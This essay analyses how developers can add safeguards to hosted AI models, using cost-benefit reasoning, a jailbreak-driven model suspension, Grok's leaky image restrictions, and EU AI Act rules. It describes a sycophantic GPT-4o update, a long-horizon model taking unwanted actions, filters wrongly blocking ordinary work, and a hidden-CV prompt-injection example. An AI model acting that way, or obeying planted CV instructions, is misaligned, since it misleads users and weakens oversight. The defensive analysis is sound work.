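Most people at risk from a misused chatbot are members of the public, so the choice of factor is between 2 and 10. The factor of 3 applies to workers, but it is a useful intermediate case. HSE believes the choice should reflect how many people could die at once, because society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. This supports a factor near 10 for a filter against biological weapons and a lower one for a filter against petty fraud.

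### A worked example

Suppose misuse of a hosted model causes expected harm of £400,000 a month, and a new filter would reduce this to £100,000. The filter costs £2 million to integrate and £150,000 a month to run. Fitting it causes no harm, so *I* is zero. These figures are invented.

| | 24 months left | 3 months left |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | £2 million | £2 million |
| Running costs | £3.6 million | £0.45 million |
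| Total cost | £5.6 million | £2.45 million |
| Harm avoided | £7.2 million | £0.9 million |
| Cost divided by benefit | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Required at a factor of 2? | Yes | No |
| Required at a factor of 3? | Yes | Yes |
| Required at a factor of 10? | Yes | Yes |

With two years left, the filter is worth fitting even on an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. With three months left, the answer depends on the disproportion factor. If *F* is the integration cost and *R* the monthly running cost, the developer must fit the filter once the remaining life reaches

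*T* = *F* / (*D* × *B* − *R*).

This comes to about 4.4 months at a factor of 2, 2.7 months at a factor of 3 and three weeks at a factor of 10.

Cheaper computing reduces the cost of protecting a short-lived model only modestly, because most of that cost is the engineers' work in connecting the filter. If the running cost in the example fell to a fortieth, or £3,750 a month, which is about the saving in computing that Cunningham and colleagues achieved, the ratio of cost to benefit over 24 months would fall from 0.78 to 0.29. Over three months it would fall only from 2.7 to 2.2, still too high to require the filter at a factor of 2.

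Assuming that *I* is zero also matters more for a short-lived model. If harm worth £100,000 a month moved to the company's older model, the 24-month ratio would rise to about 1.2, and the filter would still be required at every factor in the table. The three-month ratio would rise to 4.1, so a factor of 3 would no longer be enough to require the filter.

Over two years, discounting changes the ratio by less than 1% at the rates in HSE's guidance, which are 3.5% a year for costs and an effective 1.5% for safety benefits. The rate for benefits is lower because HSE expects people to value safety more as they grow richer.

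### How short lives can defeat the duty

Suppose the company replaces its model every three months. At a factor of 2, it can refuse the filter for the first model because the cost is 2.7 times the benefit. It can refuse the filter for each later model for the same reason. After two years, it has run eight models without the filter, and the public has suffered £7.2 million of harm that the filter would have prevented.

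A company that ran one model for the same two years would have had to fit the filter, even though the filter and the danger to the public are the same in both cases. The results differ only because the first company counts the full £2 million integration cost against each model. If it could connect the filter once and keep it in place as the models changed, the total cost would be £5.6 million, well below the benefit.

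A company could honestly weigh cost against risk for each model and, without intending to, never find a retrofit justified. Some models, such as GPT-4.5, are sold only briefly, and a filter may become available only when a model is close to retirement.

The problem almost disappears at a factor of 10, because any model with more than about three weeks left would need the filter. The problem is most serious for moderate risks and for safeguards that are expensive to install but cheap to run.

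### Whether to judge the model or the service

One solution is to apply the test to the service through which people use the models. HSE's principles support this by telling duty-holders not to consider hazards "in a slice of time". ONR expects operators of long projects to assess risk over the whole period. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, adds that a safety case shouldn't focus on curtailing an activity simply to reduce the annualised risk. Dividing a continuous service into three-month models has a similar effect, even if the company has a good commercial reason to do so.

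The way companies retire models also suggests that customers are buying a continuing service. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, its *Model deprecations* recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the replacement. The German IT company T-Systems, which offers other companies' models on its platform, plans to drop seven of them on 30 November 2026, and its *Scheduled for Retirement* suggests a successor to each from the same developer. People who misuse a model can switch to its successor as easily as other users can.

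However, there are good reasons to assess each model separately. A successor may be more capable, and therefore more dangerous, or it may need a new version of the safeguard, as it would if the safeguard were a probe. If the company had to repeat all the integration work for each of the eight models, the total cost would be £19.6 million, and treating the models as one service would leave the ratio at 2.7.

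In practice, some of the work will carry over to the seven successors. At a factor of 2, the two-year service must have the filter if adding it to each one costs no more than about £1.26 million, so the company should estimate how much of the original £2 million it would have to spend again each time.

The example doesn't depend on distant predictions. This answers another objection, that a service has no natural end and so someone could justify an expensive safeguard by spreading its cost over ten years of imagined future models. If the integration work carries over in full, the filter is required at a factor of 2 once the company expects to run just one successor. That successor is hardly speculative if the company has already told customers which model to use next. Over six months the cost would be £2.9 million and the benefit £1.8 million, a ratio of 1.6.

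Judging the service only as a whole could also hide a dangerous model among several safer ones. HSE avoids a similar problem on physical sites by also asking owners to consider each location separately. The best rule for AI would require a safeguard if it passes the test for either the service or the individual model. The company could then spread shared costs over successive models while still counting the full risk from each one.

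ONR lets an operator that builds a series of reactors to the same design use the last one as a template without reopening every ALARP argument, provided the overall risk is low and the timescale is reasonable. The operator must still take account of what it has learned. An AI developer could likewise reuse its reasoning from one model to the next, but not a decision to reject a safeguard because the model had little time left in service. Once there is a successor, the safeguard can reduce risk for longer, which makes its cost easier to justify.

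### Fixing the end date

An owner that really does plan to close a service soon can still change its mind, which is why ONR wants the end date to be "irrevocably fixed".

Planned retirement dates can move by more than a decade. Two British nuclear power stations, Hartlepool and Heysham 1, were originally due to stop generating in 2014, but their operator, EDF Energy, later extended their lives to March 2026, according to NucNet's *Working Beyond The Design Life Of A Nuclear Energy Plant*. If someone had rejected a safeguard in 2012 because it would be useful for only two years, the stations could have run without it for about 14.

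Most published dates for AI models are even less firm. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls them tentative and lists many as "not sooner than" a given day. Customers can count on a model until that day, but it may run longer. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, will retire no sooner than 5 February 2027. Someone using that date in early October 2026 would put *T* at four months, just too short to require the example's filter at a factor of 2, even though the model might run for another year.

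Anthropic will retire Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, about 14 months after its release, but announced the date only two months ahead. Before such an announcement, a developer could estimate how long a model will stay available from how long its earlier models lasted.

Retirement may not end a model's use either. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available after retiring it, and hopes eventually to make other past models available again. But Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number it serves, which gives it a strong reason to retire them. Retirement is therefore likely, but a likely closure isn't enough to meet ONR's condition.

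A developer that wants to rely on a model's short remaining life could publicly commit to fitting the safeguard if the model runs past its end date. If it broke the commitment, the months since its first refusal should count towards *T*. Otherwise a company could repeatedly extend a model's life by three months and refuse the filter each time. In its 2026 draft, ONR tells inspectors to be cautious when an operator repeatedly extends a period of heightened risk because it hasn't finished the necessary work.

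### If the harm estimate is wrong

The monthly harm figure is the least reliable number in the example. The table shows what happens if the filter prevents ten times as much harm as the developer thinks, or a tenth as much.

| Months left | Harm avoided each month | Cost divided by benefit | Factors at which the filter is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | £3 million | 0.08 | 2, 3 and 10 |
| 24 | £300,000 | 0.78 | 2, 3 and 10 |
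| 24 | £30,000 | 7.8 | 10 only |
| 3 | £3 million | 0.27 | 2, 3 and 10 |
| 3 | £300,000 | 2.7 | 3 and 10 |
| 3 | £30,000 | 27 | None |

For the three-month model, the error can change the filter from clearly worth buying to not required. In the lowest estimate, the filter's running cost alone is five times its benefit, so the filter would not be required under a factor of 2 or 3, however long the model ran.

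A tenfold error is quite possible when estimating the risk of rare disasters. The original £400,000 a month could represent a 1 in 2,500 chance each month of a catastrophe costing £1 billion. If the true chance were 1 in 250, the developer would still have about a 91% chance of seeing no catastrophe in two years, so it would learn very little from two years without one about which estimate was right. Frequent harms such as fraud are easier to measure, because the developer can count cases and see whether they fall.

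Cunningham and colleagues report more than 1,700 hours of attacks on their filter. This is useful evidence of how hard the filter is to beat, but not of how many people would have caused harm without it, or how much harm they would have caused.

HSE expects owners to test how far their conclusions depend on uncertain figures, and warns that some inputs may vary by a factor of 3 or more. It doesn't regard a refusal as compelling if the cost exceeds the limit by less than that factor, unless the owner has already used the extreme value. The three-month model's ratio of 2.7 is about 1.4 times the limit of 2, so the refusal that left eight models unprotected would be weak even at the lowest disproportion factor.

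With a margin of 3 for uncertainty, the case for refusing the retrofit is compelling only when the model has about five weeks left in service. With a margin of 10, that falls to about ten days. This is a demanding standard, but a developer can narrow the margin by collecting better evidence of misuse.

### Why regulators don't accept the calculation alone

Britain's Health and Safety Executive says a cost-benefit analysis can't by itself show that a risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and can't excuse a breach of a statutory duty or "what is evidently poor engineering". The Office for Nuclear Regulation and the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), take the same view. ORR adds that most day-to-day safety decisions don't need a quantitative analysis.

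The AI example shows why this caution is sensible. The developer estimates the harm, prices the work, chooses the retirement date and has to argue for a disproportion factor between 2 and 10. A developer that wanted to avoid adding the filter could probably find defensible-looking figures to justify leaving it out. Even an honest developer might compare the filter only with doing nothing, and overlook a cheaper measure such as stricter account checks for the model's last three months.

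ONR therefore first asks what more the duty-holder could do to reduce the risk, and why it shouldn't do that. Numbers can support the answer to the second question, but the duty-holder must also explain its engineering reasons and give evidence for them. HSE doesn't let owners use a cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. If a filter became good practice for models already in service, a developer following that rule could not use a three-month calculation to justify leaving it out.

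## Upgrading, restricting or withdrawing a hosted model

A developer that decides a hosted model needs more protection can restrict a risky feature within hours, add an external safeguard within days or weeks, and later replace the model with a retrained version. If these measures are too slow or too weak, the developer can suspend the model until a fix is ready or withdraw it permanently.

This order starts with the measures that disrupt users least, and a developer can stop once the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). If the danger is severe and no quick restriction would contain it, the developer should skip the earlier steps and suspend the model. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects much the same of an operator whose plant poses an intolerable risk.

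For lesser dangers, the developer has to decide whether to keep the model running while engineers work on the fix. Suppose a suspension would cost the company *S* a day in lost income, plus a fixed amount *F* because some customers would leave for good. If the fix will take *n* days and the model would cause harm worth *b* a day in the meantime, the developer should, by analogy with ALARP, suspend the model unless

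*F* + *S* × *n* > *D* × *b* × *n*,

where *D* is the disproportion factor. Take invented figures of £5 million for *F*, £500,000 for *S* and £400,000 for *b*, with a factor of 3. The developer may keep the model running if the fix will take a week, but should suspend it if the fix will take eight days or more. A slow fix therefore strengthens the case for suspension, while a good interim restriction weakens it by reducing *b*.

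Like ALARP, the formula leaves out customers' losses, which are usually small when a developer adds a filter but can be large when it withdraws a model. The developer should estimate these losses separately and give customers as much notice as it safely can.

### Quick restrictions on Grok

On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation and editing in its chatbot Grok to paying subscribers. Nolan (2026) reports that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of sexualised images of people every hour without their consent. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a separate analysis of more than 20,000 Grok images, which found that about 2% showed people who appeared to be minors.

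A payment record makes abusers easier to trace, but it doesn't stop a subscriber from making the images. TechSpot reported that the restriction stopped only free users who replied publicly to Grok's account on the social network X, so people could still edit images on X's desktop site or by pressing and holding a picture in its app. The separate Grok app still generated pictures without a subscription, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

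On 14 January, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also promised to block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. A day later, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter images through an edit button, although X had said that only subscribers could edit images.

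Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters then tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and one another. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%), many of which said that the person was vulnerable. In late January it did so for 29 of 43 (67%), a drop that could be due to chance. Grok's public account was no longer producing as many of these images, so X had fixed the public route but not the private one.

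ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests, so the protection was technically possible. Few legitimate users would have lost much if xAI had switched off the editing of real people's photographs on every access route until it had a working filter. Instead, xAI made a partial fix, and the people in the pictures bore most of the harm.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X in January 2026, but gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating how the separate Grok service created images. Ofcom (2026) says that xAI nevertheless restricted images of real people in revealing clothing on that service at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the Reuters results, unless the restrictions came later, covered only some users or worked badly. The company, now called SpaceXAI, has since blocked people with UK internet addresses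 from using the service's image tools for pornography. By October, Ofcom still hadn't decided whether X had broken the law.

### Filters and rerouting

An external safeguard, such as a filter, is often the best choice for business customers. Many companies build software on one dated version of a model, which the provider promises not to change, and test that version carefully. Adding a filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, so most answers stay the same and the customer mainly has to check for new refusals. The drawback is that the filter will block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

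A host can send a suspicious request to a safer model instead of refusing it, so the user may still get an answer. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. This gave people using the older GPT-4o some of the protection of newer models without changing GPT-4o itself, but it angered users who had chosen GPT-4o deliberately. Anthropic also sends requests blocked on Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, but it notifies users when this happens. Such notices take very little effort to provide and let users report mistakes.

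### A retrained model and the way back from it

Retraining can give a model protection that filters can't, but it can also change other behaviour unintentionally. This happened with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, although the update's purpose wasn't to add a safeguard. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

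OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the probable cause. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

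By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system instructions late that night, which it says removed much of the harm, and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The faulty version therefore ran for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

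OpenAI could recover this quickly because it still had an acceptable earlier version. Rolling back doesn't help if the fault is a missing safeguard, because the earlier version lacks it too. A developer should still keep the old weights ready until it has confirmed that the retrained model works reliably.

Business customers also have to repeat their tests when a retrained model replaces the old one. They can postpone this if the provider keeps the old version available, but then they also keep its weaknesses. One compromise is for the provider to run both versions for a fixed period, with an external safeguard around the old one.

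### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong filters against its use in cyberattacks. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, the company switched off both models for everyone.

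*Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that the order was an export control directive from the Department of Commerce. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

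Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including the company's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result.

Even if the results are right, ALARP gives little weight to the argument that misusers could go to a competitor. But misusers could also use Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic kept selling throughout the suspension, so on Anthropic's figures, switching off Fable 5 prevented very little of the harm that the Amazon report described. The government may have feared that the same method would unlock something worse, but that judgement is hard to assess because Anthropic says the order gave no specific details of the security concern.

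The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable future models and to warn it promptly about serious jailbreaks.

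A suspension affects every customer at once, and this one came without notice. Anthropic might have limited the damage if it had known more about its users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to verify users' nationality. Such checks intrude on privacy, but without them a host may have to cut off everyone to exclude a few. The government took a less drastic approach to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, asking the company to release it only to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

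Developers and governments also had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use, and how easily people can find them. A jailbreak with low scores would normally need only a better filter. One that gave even experts a large advantage, worked on many targets and needed only one prompt could justify suspending the model. But companies have an incentive to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models, so someone independent should check the scores.

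### A pause before public release

Suspending a model causes much less disruption before customers depend on it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI hadn't anticipated in its tests, so OpenAI paused access. The pause mainly disrupted OpenAI's own staff and research.

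Before restoring access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of the model's actions, because steps that look harmless separately can add up to something the user would not have approved. The monitor can pause the work and prompt the user to check it.

OpenAI then recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. This evidence is useful but limited, because OpenAI couldn't recreate the situations exactly and the model didn't always behave the same way twice, so restoring only limited internal access was sensible.

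### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. It first removed the model on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored access for paying subscribers after many of them objected (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had gained the warmth people missed. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

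OpenAI didn't present the retirement as a safety measure, though Wu notes that the company had earlier cited less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Permanently withdrawing a hosted model removes all the risks of its continued use at once, and the developer no longer has to maintain old safeguards, but people lose whatever they valued in the model.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the first removal. About 27% expressed a personal attachment to GPT-4o, such as seeing it as a companion. Other people depended on it for work, and one wrote that losing it without notice was "a huge blow to business". Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that people also questioned whether the replacements were adequate. Both studies covered people who chose to join a protest, so they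 show what users objected to but not how common the objections were among users overall.

Two weeks is very little time to move a business to another model, and OpenAI gave some customers longer. Organisations could keep using GPT-4o until April in Custom GPTs, tailored chatbots built inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also lets large customers turn on some older models for a limited transition period. Developers who used the programming interface (API) had a different set of dates.

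| Way of using GPT-4o | When access ended |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| API name that tracked ChatGPT's current version of GPT-4o | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs for business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| Fixed API version of November 2024 | Still listed in August 2026 |

OpenAI had planned to bring the later improvements to a fixed version, but Wu found that it hadn't done so by August 2026. Customers who preferred the later GPT-4o therefore had no fixed copy of it to keep, and the fixed copy that remained available was the older version. If OpenAI had needed to withdraw GPT-4o because of a serious danger, these staggered dates would have left part of the danger in place for months.

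Notice periods should depend on the reason for withdrawal. A developer retiring a model to save money can give customers months of notice. If it is withdrawing the model because of a danger that filters can't contain, it may have to shut the model down the same day and help customers move afterwards.

### Testing in stages

A staged rollout releases a change to a few users first, then to everyone if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this with the April 2025 update, but the trial didn't reveal the model's flattery because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the new model, and they did. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users, which it later called "the wrong call".

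A small trial can also miss a fault because the fault is rare. If a harmful answer occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that a trial of *m* conversations contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*.

If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including an example. The developer would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the fault when it appeared. The developer should therefore decide before the trial what to look for and which results would stop the rollout. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user ratings look good.

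Rolling out an urgent filter in stages leaves everyone outside the trial unprotected. The developer can instead run the filter on all traffic without blocking anything, count its mistakes, and then switch it on for everyone at once.

### Protection lost elsewhere

A new model may handle one danger better and another worse. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models in 14 invented conversations about subjects such as grief, self-harm and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times per model and scored the answers out of 10.

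| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |
| Overall | 9.07 | 9.20 |

The overall scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini don't differ significantly, but GPT-5-mini was better at detecting that someone was in danger and worse at withholding advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. When a child began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8.

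Keeman and Keeman work for the firm whose automated scoring tool they used, and the tool relies on a language model's judgement. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller version of GPT-5, so the full-size model might do better. Even so, the pattern shows why a developer should run its full set of safety tests on both the old and new models and compare the results for each danger. If the new model does worse on one, the developer can add a filter for it before moving users to the new model.

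### Counting wrongful refusals

A filter can pass every security test and still be a poor retrofit if it blocks too much ordinary work. The filter that allowed Anthropic to relaunch Fable 5 flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this at the relaunch but didn't say how many more. The developer should measure refusals separately for groups whose work is likely to be blocked, such as programmers or nurses, because a low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate in a small profession.

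Anthropic had accepted an even greater loss of usefulness in biology, where Fable 5 at first blocked almost every question. In August 2026, it reported that a rewritten filter had cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. It argued that the alternative to a strict first version would have been to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That is a reasonable defence, provided the company does refine the filter.

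Fewer refusals don't necessarily mean a more accurate filter. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the successor's cybersecurity safeguards wrongly block 60% fewer requests, partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. A developer that relaxes its rules should report that change separately from any improvement in the filter, and test again whether the newly permitted answers help attackers. The change also weakens the case for June's suspension, since most of what the Amazon researchers had obtained was help finding vulnerabilities.

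### Checking every route

The Grok case shows how easily a company can fix one route to a model and miss the rest. Before switching on a safeguard, the host should list every way of reaching the model. For a large provider, the list is likely to include its website and apps, the API, older dated versions, custom chatbots, partner clouds, and its own staff and contractors. Anthropic's biology filters did not cover contractors for almost a year.

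Partner clouds need particular attention because another company runs part of the service. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic first restored it on its own platforms and said it would restore access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as quickly as possible. A developer shouldn't reopen access through a partner until it has confirmed that the new safeguard works there.

The host should then send the same set of forbidden requests by every route, from free and paid accounts and from different countries. This needn't take much work. Nine reporters exposed Grok's failure with 98 prompts, and xAI could have run the same check before announcing a fix. The host should repeat the test after each software update, since an update can disconnect a filter without anyone noticing.

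### Updating the written safety case

After the checks, the developer should revise its safety case. No general law requires this of AI developers, though those that have signed the EU's Code of Practice must update their Model Reports after some changes. The revised case should name the versions and routes that the safeguard covers, and explain why any others don't need it. X's January statement mentioned Grok's account and Grok within X but not the separate app. Someone would probably have noticed the omission if the company had been required to justify it in writing.

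The case should give the evidence against the safeguard as well as for it. Anthropic's 99% figure for Fable 5 would be easier to interpret if it were reported with the number of attempts, the results for variations on the technique and the increase in wrongful refusals. The developer should also record doubts that it overruled. OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o before the April launch, and a rule requiring a written answer to their concerns might have delayed the launch.

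Finally, the developer should say who can reverse the change and when. It can set a limit in advance, such as a rate of wrongful refusals or a number of successful attacks, and name a person with the authority to restore the old version or suspend the model, even at a weekend. OpenAI, for example, discovered its problem with GPT-4o on a Sunday and changed the model's instructions that night.

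## When an updated model counts as a new product

Adding a safeguard can change a product enough that it legally counts as a new one. The developer may then have to reassess it, and it may no longer qualify for the more lenient rules that apply to older products. The developer can avoid both by leaving the product unchanged, so a rule meant to protect the public can discourage companies from making their products safer.

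Suppose a company sells software that uses AI to rank job applicants. Some applicants hide instructions in their CVs, such as "rank this candidate first", in white text that only the software reads. A filter to block these instructions costs €200,000 and removes risk worth €150,000 (all figures are invented). By analogy with ALARP, and with a disproportion factor of 2, the company should add the filter because it costs less than €300,000, twice the value of the risk removed. But if adding it also triggered €400,000 of legal compliance work, the total cost would be €600,000, and the company could refuse.

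That calculation makes the law look slightly worse than it is, because compliance work should also make the product safer. If the work removed another €150,000 of risk, the limit would rise to €600,000 and the company would have to go ahead.

### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of its use. High-risk systems include those for listed purposes, such as hiring and law enforcement, and safety components of certain regulated products. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. For most of the listed purposes, providers do this check themselves.

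*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains when a change to a released AI system counts as a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) of the Act. It counts if the provider didn't foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment, and if the change either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding guide to EU product law, providers can skip tests on anything the change doesn't affect.

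A provider can avoid a new assessment by planning for a change in the first assessment. Article 43(4) expressly allows this for systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider sets the limits of the change in advance and documents them. For example, the hiring company could plan to retrain its software every year on recent applications. It would probably need a new assessment if it also started using the software to choose employees for promotion or to judge applicants from videos.

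It is less clear whether an unplanned safeguard is a substantial modification. Read literally, "affects" covers improvements as well as damage, so a filter that made the hiring software more robust would count. The Blue Guide's narrower test requires a new kind of hazard or a higher level of risk. The narrower reading is better for safeguards because lawmakers based the AI Act's concept on existing product law. A recital to the Cyber Resilience Act similarly excludes security updates that reduce risk without changing a product's purpose.

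A safeguard can still create a new risk. A filter that checks CVs for hidden text might mistake unusual formatting for it and reject more applicants who write in certain languages or use accessibility software. The company should compare results for different groups before and after adding the filter, and keep the comparison as evidence that it didn't need a new assessment.

CERRE says changes to filters and unlearning may alter a system's risks. It also urges the AI Office not to define substantial modification so broadly that providers stop improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or contributed to CERRE's work, and they would benefit from a lenient rule, although CERRE says the research was independent. CERRE's argument against a broad definition is strong for safeguards but weaker for other improvements, such as greater autonomy,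 which can make a system more dangerous.

Official guidance has been slow to arrive. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk. In June, CERRE was still waiting for the planned guidelines on substantial modification.

The guidelines will also have to deal with minor updates that together amount to a substantial modification. CERRE suggests checking for this periodically, though it acknowledges the extra work for providers. In another of CERRE's examples, one hospital AI system estimates the risk of surgery and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. An update that makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients could make the second, unchanged system less reliable, and a check of the updated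 system alone would miss this.

If a provider tests a new version of a high-risk system on some of its live users, the authorities might treat even that test as deploying a modified system. Running a new filter without acting on its output should be legally safer, because it doesn't change anyone's result.

### High-risk systems already in service

Under Article 111(2), most high-risk systems already on the market when the new requirements begin to apply come under the Act only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Following the Omnibus, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A recital to the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification.

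European Union lawmakers explained in 2026 that the exemption covers a type and model of system, so if the hiring company lawfully sells one copy before December 2027, it can keep selling identical ones afterwards. If the design changes significantly after that date, the system would have to meet all the relevant requirements, including the conformity assessment. Adding one safeguard might therefore mean the company has to pay to comply with the whole Act.

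The exemption can also be hard to apply to older systems. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there may be no record of which changes its provider had planned. The provider could write a change plan now but can't be sure the authorities will accept one written outside a formal assessment.

However, only changes made from the application date, 2 December 2027, onward end the exemption. The hiring company can improve its software before then without losing the exemption, and should add any worthwhile safeguards in that time. After that date, it has a reason to avoid adding safeguards, because doing so could end the exemption.

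The rule for public authorities avoids most of this problem. High-risk systems intended for their use must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone changes them. A provider can delay compliance for a few years by leaving such a system unchanged, but can't avoid it permanently. The deadline in Article 111(3) for older general-purpose models has the same advantage. Lawmakers could have set a final date for every older high-risk system, perhaps with more time for small companies.

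### When a customer makes the change

A business customer might want to add the CV filter itself. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The same happens if a company uses a lower-risk system for a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants with a general chatbot, even if it makes no technical change. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal blog datalawgy, notes that a company can also become the provider by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.

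The original provider is then no longer responsible as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The Omnibus specifies that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing where relevant. It also added fines for providers that don't cooperate. The original provider avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

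CERRE found no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about a modification. A provider that doesn't know about a customer's filter might later release an update that disables it. A customer that wants a safeguard should usually ask the provider to add it, since the provider can test it with future updates and offer it to other customers.

### General-purpose models

Article 3(23) applies to AI systems, so it doesn't determine when a general-purpose model becomes a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address that question. As Orrick explains, anything the original provider does to develop a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. Fine-tuning by the provider, or by someone working on its behalf, never creates a new model.

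This rule helps retrofitting because a developer can strengthen an old model's refusals without the law treating it as a new model. A model released before August 2025 should keep its 2027 deadline, though the developer must still keep its documentation up to date. The rule's weakness is that it also covers harmful changes. A developer could use later training to make an old model much more capable and still claim the extra time.

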